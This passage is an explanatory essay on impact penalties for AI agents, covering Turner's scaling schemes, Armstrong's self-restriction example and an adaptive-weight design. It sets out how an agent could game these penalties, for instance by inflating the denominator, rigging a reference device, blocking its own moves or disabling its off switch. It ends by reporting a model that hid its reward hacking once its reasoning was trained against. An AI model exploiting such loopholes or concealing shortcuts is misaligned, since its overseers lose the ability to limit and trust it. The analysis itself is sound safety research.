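Turner has proposed two versions of the unit. In their 2019 experiments, Turner and colleagues used the agent's total attainable utility under inaction, which is the sum of Vᵢ over all the auxiliary goals if the agent does nothing at this step. His 2018 version uses the measured impact of a small reference act. Turner imagined a device that makes one paperclip, using a tiny amount of energy, when it receives a signal. At each step the agent estimates the raw penalty for sending the signal and uses that estimate as the unit.

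In both versions the penalty is a fraction, so it shrinks if the denominator grows. With β at 1, a raw penalty of 5 becomes 0.5 if the denominator is 10 and 0.05 if it is 100. An agent that raises the denominator from 10 to 100 once is penalized a tenth as much for everything it does afterwards.

### Why no agent finished above a weight of 1

In the 2019 experiments, agents with β above 1 never finished, because reaching the goal cost them exactly β. That figure comes from the first scaling term. Once the episode ends, every Vᵢ is zero, so the raw penalty is

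Σ | 0 − Vᵢ(no-op) | = Σ Vᵢ(no-op)

which is exactly the scale. The fraction is therefore 1 whatever the goals, the world or the discount factor.

In one way the scaling term worked as intended, because the threshold was the same everywhere even though the auxiliary goals were random and the worlds differed. But the derivation also shows a weakness in the scaling, which is that the penalty for an action that only reduces the agent's abilities can't exceed β, since the action can't reduce them by more than their total. With β at 0.67, an agent offered 2 points for an action that ruins everything else it could do would accept and come out 1.33 points ahead.

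### Growing the denominator

With total attainable utility as the scale, the agent raises the denominator by becoming more capable. The penalty counts that as a change, so the agent has to pay for it, but the price depends on how quickly the change happens. These figures follow from the formula, with β at 1 and all abilities moving together:

| Change in total ability | In a single step | In steps of 10% |
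|---|---|---|
| From 10 to 100 | 9 | About 2.4 |
| From 100 to 10 | 0.9 | About 2.2 |

The total penalty is smaller when gains are made in small steps, because each step is divided by a scale that has already grown, and when losses happen all at once. A designer would want neither incentive, since people are more likely to notice and stop a sudden change than a gradual one, and a sudden loss leaves no time to intervene.

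Suppose an agent's work consists of acts with a raw penalty of 5. Raising the scale from 10 to 100 lowers the measured penalty for each act by 0.45. These reductions make up for the penalty for growing by the sixth act if the agent grows gradually, but take 20 acts to do so if it grows in one leap.

The published gridworlds could hardly have revealed this, because their auxiliary rewards were random numbers between 0 and 1. With γ at 0.996, no goal can be worth more than 250. The best of 20 random rewards averages about 0.95, so an agent that can reach 20 states starts close to that limit and has little room to inflate the scale. An agent that can earn money or acquire computers starts much further from any limit.

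### Rigging the paperclip

With the paperclip as the unit, the agent could rewire the device so that the signal starts up a whole factory, without becoming more capable itself. It never has to send the signal, because the unit depends only on what would happen if it did. An agent that worsens its own default also exploits a comparison with a hypothetical outcome.

In Turner's version, the task is worth between 0 and 1, and β is 1/N, where N is the number of units of impact the agent is allowed. In one of his examples, the task is to spill paint on a square, which has a raw penalty of 0.25. With N at 1 and a unit of 0.5, the scaled penalty is 0.5 and the agent spills the paint. With a unit of 0.2, the scaled penalty would be 1.25 and the agent would do nothing. The size of the unit can therefore determine whether the agent acts, and Turner proposed three patches to protect the unit.

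The first is a penalty of 1.01 for any action that the agent expects to raise the unit. Since the task is worth at most 1, the penalty outweighs any possible gain. This stops the rewiring if the agent's forecast is right. But a strict rule would also forbid the many harmless actions that raise the unit slightly, perhaps by moving the agent closer to the device. If the rule instead ignored rises of up to 1% per action, the agent could double the unit in 70 actions and increase it tenfold in about 230. The rule also doesn't cover rises that the agent didn't expect, such as when an owner replaces the device with a bigger one.

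The second patch closes most of that gap. The agent always divides by the smallest non-zero unit it has ever measured, and each measurement can itself be the smallest non-zero result from 50 similar acts. If the unit rises from 10 to 100, the agent still divides by 10, and an act with a raw penalty of 5 still gets a scaled penalty of 0.5β. Raising the unit gradually doesn't help either. But if a reading is too low, the error is permanent. A single faulty reading of 0.01 would raise the penalty for that act to 500β, and the agent might never do anything useful again. Erring toward larger penalties is probably right for a safety device, though its owner might soon stop using it. The patch can't correct a unit that was too large from the beginning, unless a later reading is lower.

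The third patch deals with a unit of zero, which the formula can't divide by. The agent then incurs a penalty of 1.01 for every action except the no-op, so it stays idle. Turner suggests having it report this so that people can take it offline. A zero can arise when an agent is certain that someone will soon shut it down whatever it does. All its later abilities are then zero in both futures, so without the patch even a disaster would look harmless, and the agent could cause one just before the shutdown.

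The same rule makes an all-powerful agent do nothing. If it can undo anything instantly, no act changes its abilities and the unit is zero. Turner calls this result trivial, and it has little bearing on an agent that is merely very powerful. Suppose making a paperclip changes such an agent's abilities by 0.001 and seizing a power station changes them by 0.002. Seizing the power station then counts as two units, well within a budget of ten. Turner expected large and small impacts to shrink in proportion as an agent grows more powerful, which would keep the penalty for seizing the power station high, but he listed the ordering of impacts among his open questions.

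### Getting at the numerator

An agent can also shrink the raw penalty. In the 2018 version, the auxiliary goals depend on what the agent observes. Turner described an agent that builds a device to detect which goal it is pursuing and show it images that suit that goal. Its measured ability at every auxiliary goal stays the same, so the penalty doesn't restrain it from pursuing its real task.

An early draft of the formula also penalized the agent only for the plan ahead, not for what it had already done. If pressing a button carried a penalty of 0.1 and the agent expected a reward that never came, it would keep pressing, because each new plan ignored the earlier penalties. Turner added all past penalties to any plan that involves acting. After ten failed presses the accumulated penalty is 1, which no task's reward can outweigh, so the agent stops. The accumulated penalty resets to zero at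 the end of each long period, for which he suggested 100 years. An agent that can delay its effects until after the reset isn't penalized for them.

Turner hoped to catch such tricks with his rule against actions that don't bring the agent closer to its goal. Neither rewiring the paperclip device nor building the machine that shows images does that. But becoming more capable usually does, so the rule permits the most natural way to inflate the first scaling term.

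### Using the task as the auxiliary goal

By 2020 Turner had come to see the penalty mainly as a limit on power, and he redesigned it for agents much more capable than people. Such an agent might find a way to become far better at its own task without becoming measurably better at the auxiliary goals. So he made the task itself the auxiliary goal, reasoning that any improvement at the task would then show up in the penalty.

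He made three further changes. The penalty no longer counts reward that the agent receives immediately, because that would punish it for doing its job. It counts only gains, since giving up some ability at the task isn't a grab for power. And it has a new denominator, because dividing by attainable utility had weakened the penalty as the agent grew stronger. Let V(s) be the most task reward the agent can collect from state s, and V₀(s) the most it can collect if it first does nothing for one step. The cost of an action is

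β · max( V(after acting) − V(after doing nothing), 0 ) / ( V(s) − V₀(s) )

The denominator is what the agent would lose by idling for a step. This greatly increases the penalty for small advances. Suppose that a goal worth 1 point is several steps away and γ is 0.996. If the auxiliary goal were the task itself, the penalty for each step towards it would be about 0.004β under the old scaling. Under the new scaling it would be about β, however far away the goal is, because the gain from a step almost equals the loss from idling. The last step carries no penalty, because the episode ends and the agent gains no further ability.

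Turner tested the formula on the off-switch gridworld. The earlier trial-and-error agent had disabled the switch and finished at any β up to 1. The agent using the formula did so only at β up to 0.125, the limit expected for a route with about eight penalized steps.

However, this formula penalizes an agent for pursuing its goal efficiently. Walking eight steps to water a plant incurs the same penalty as walking eight steps to disable its off switch. The formula also no longer covers side effects. If a vase has nothing to do with the task, breaking it leaves V unchanged and incurs no penalty. Critics suspected that, depending on β, such an agent would either do nothing or maximize its reward, with no cautious behaviour in between.

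A commenter on Turner's post pointed out that an agent can inflate the new denominator as well. Suppose the agent's best move would gain 5 points of future reward. Idling would lose those 5 points, so the penalty for the move is about β. If the agent first arranges a fleeting opportunity worth 50 points, idling would lose 50, and the penalty for the 5-point move falls to about a tenth of what it was, even if the agent lets the opportunity go. The commenter imagined an agent giving up distant galaxies to take control of the Milky Way with only a small penalty. Turner replied that bounded rewards would limit this, and that it would be enough for catastrophic plans to be penalized much more than reasonable ones. He also said that he didn't consider the formula safe for a highly capable AI.

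### Paying now to owe less later

An impact penalty can make an agent restrict its own options, much as a person might leave a credit card at home to avoid the temptation to spend. The agent, however, rules out actions it has no inclination to take.

Armstrong's *Dynamic inconsistency of the inaction and initial state baseline* (2020) calls an agent inconsistent over time if it would accept a loss now to limit its own later choices. His example is a robot that earns a reward for standing on a blue button eight steps away. The penalty's only auxiliary goal is standing on a red button, which is not one of the robot's own goals. The direct route starts and ends seven squares from the red button and passes within three squares of it. Along this route, the robot's ability to reach the red button rises and then falls, and the robot is penalized for both changes. It could take a 46-step detour instead.

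The robot has a third option if it can block itself from moving south for a while. The last move to the red button is southward, so the robot would have to wait for the block to end wherever it stood in the meantime. Its position during the block therefore doesn't affect its measured ability to reach the red button, and it can walk straight to the blue button without any further penalty.

In this invented example, the blue button is worth 1 point, β is 3, there is no scaling term, and a discount factor of 0.9 applies only to the red-button goal. The block lasts 14 turns.

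| Plan | Total change in ability | Net reward |
|---|---|---|
| Stay put | 0 | 0 |
| Walk directly to the blue button | 2 · (0.9³ − 0.9⁷) = 0.50 | 1 − 1.50 = −0.50 |
| Block southward moves, then walk | 0.9⁷ − 0.9¹⁵ = 0.27 | 1 − 0.82 = 0.18 |

The penalty keeps the robot at home unless the block is present, in which case the robot makes the journey that the penalty was supposed to prevent, passing the same red button and having the same effects on everything along the way.

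The other baselines don't remove the incentive. Under a starting-state or inaction baseline, the comparison robot remains seven squares from the red button. The real robot is penalized whenever it is closer than that, and it can avoid the penalty by making itself unable to reach the button in fewer than seven turns.

Counting only losses helps a little. On a single trip, the penalty before weighting is then 0.25 for the direct walk and still 0.27 for the block, so the robot has no reason to use the block. But if it makes the trip twice, the losses add up to 0.50. Permanently giving up the red button would add a penalty of 0.48 only once, however many trips the robot makes, so a penalty meant to preserve options can give an agent a reason to destroy one.

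Armstrong traced the inconsistency to measures that depend on what the agent could achieve if it chose the best actions. If the robot removes an action from its repertoire, the measured value changes. A measure based on a list of facts doesn't depend on the robot's options, so the robot gains nothing by restricting them. He also considered treating "can't move south" as part of the state of the world. The robot then counts as formally consistent, since it never removes an action from its official list, but it behaves just as before.

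Self-restriction isn't always bad. One reply to Armstrong's post observed that an agent might use it to gain power only in a narrow, specialized way, which may be what the designer wanted. Locking away tools it doesn't need makes a robot less dangerous. But if the robot blocks only the moves the penalty uses to measure it, and keeps every move its task requires, the penalty underestimates what it can do. Armstrong thought this was the underlying fault, and that subagents were just a particularly clear way to exploit it.

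### Adjusting the weight from failures

A more recent design does without a scaling term. In *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, Overman and Bayati have several overseers, which can be smaller models or simple rules, score each proposed action and a cautious baseline action. The raw penalty is the sum of the differences between the two sets of scores. After each action, the system observes a loss ℓ between 0 (no harm) and 1 and adjusts the weight:

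new β = old β + η · (ℓ − α)

Here α is the average loss the designer will tolerate and η sets the size of the adjustment. With α at 0.05 and η at 0.1, a complete failure raises β by 0.095 and a safe action lowers it by 0.005, so 19 safe actions cancel one failure.

The scale of the raw penalties no longer matters much. If an agent made all its raw penalties ten times smaller, the resulting failures would raise β until the penalty was effective again. But the designer has to be able to see the failures, because a hidden one counts as a safe action and makes the system more lenient. β also rises only after something has gone wrong, so the method suits frequent small harms better than a single catastrophe.

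Training against the visible part of a problem can also hide the rest. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes Google's safety report on its Gemini 4 Argon model. The report describes a small training run, not part of any production model, that put direct pressure on a model's written reasoning. This was not an impact penalty, since it didn't compare the world with a baseline. Terms related to reward hacking (taking shortcuts that earn reward without doing the task as intended) became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while the share of these shortcuts that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

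Signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions rose by 26%, so the model was apparently taking more shortcuts while writing about them less. In a comparable run where the reasoning was not visible, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant.
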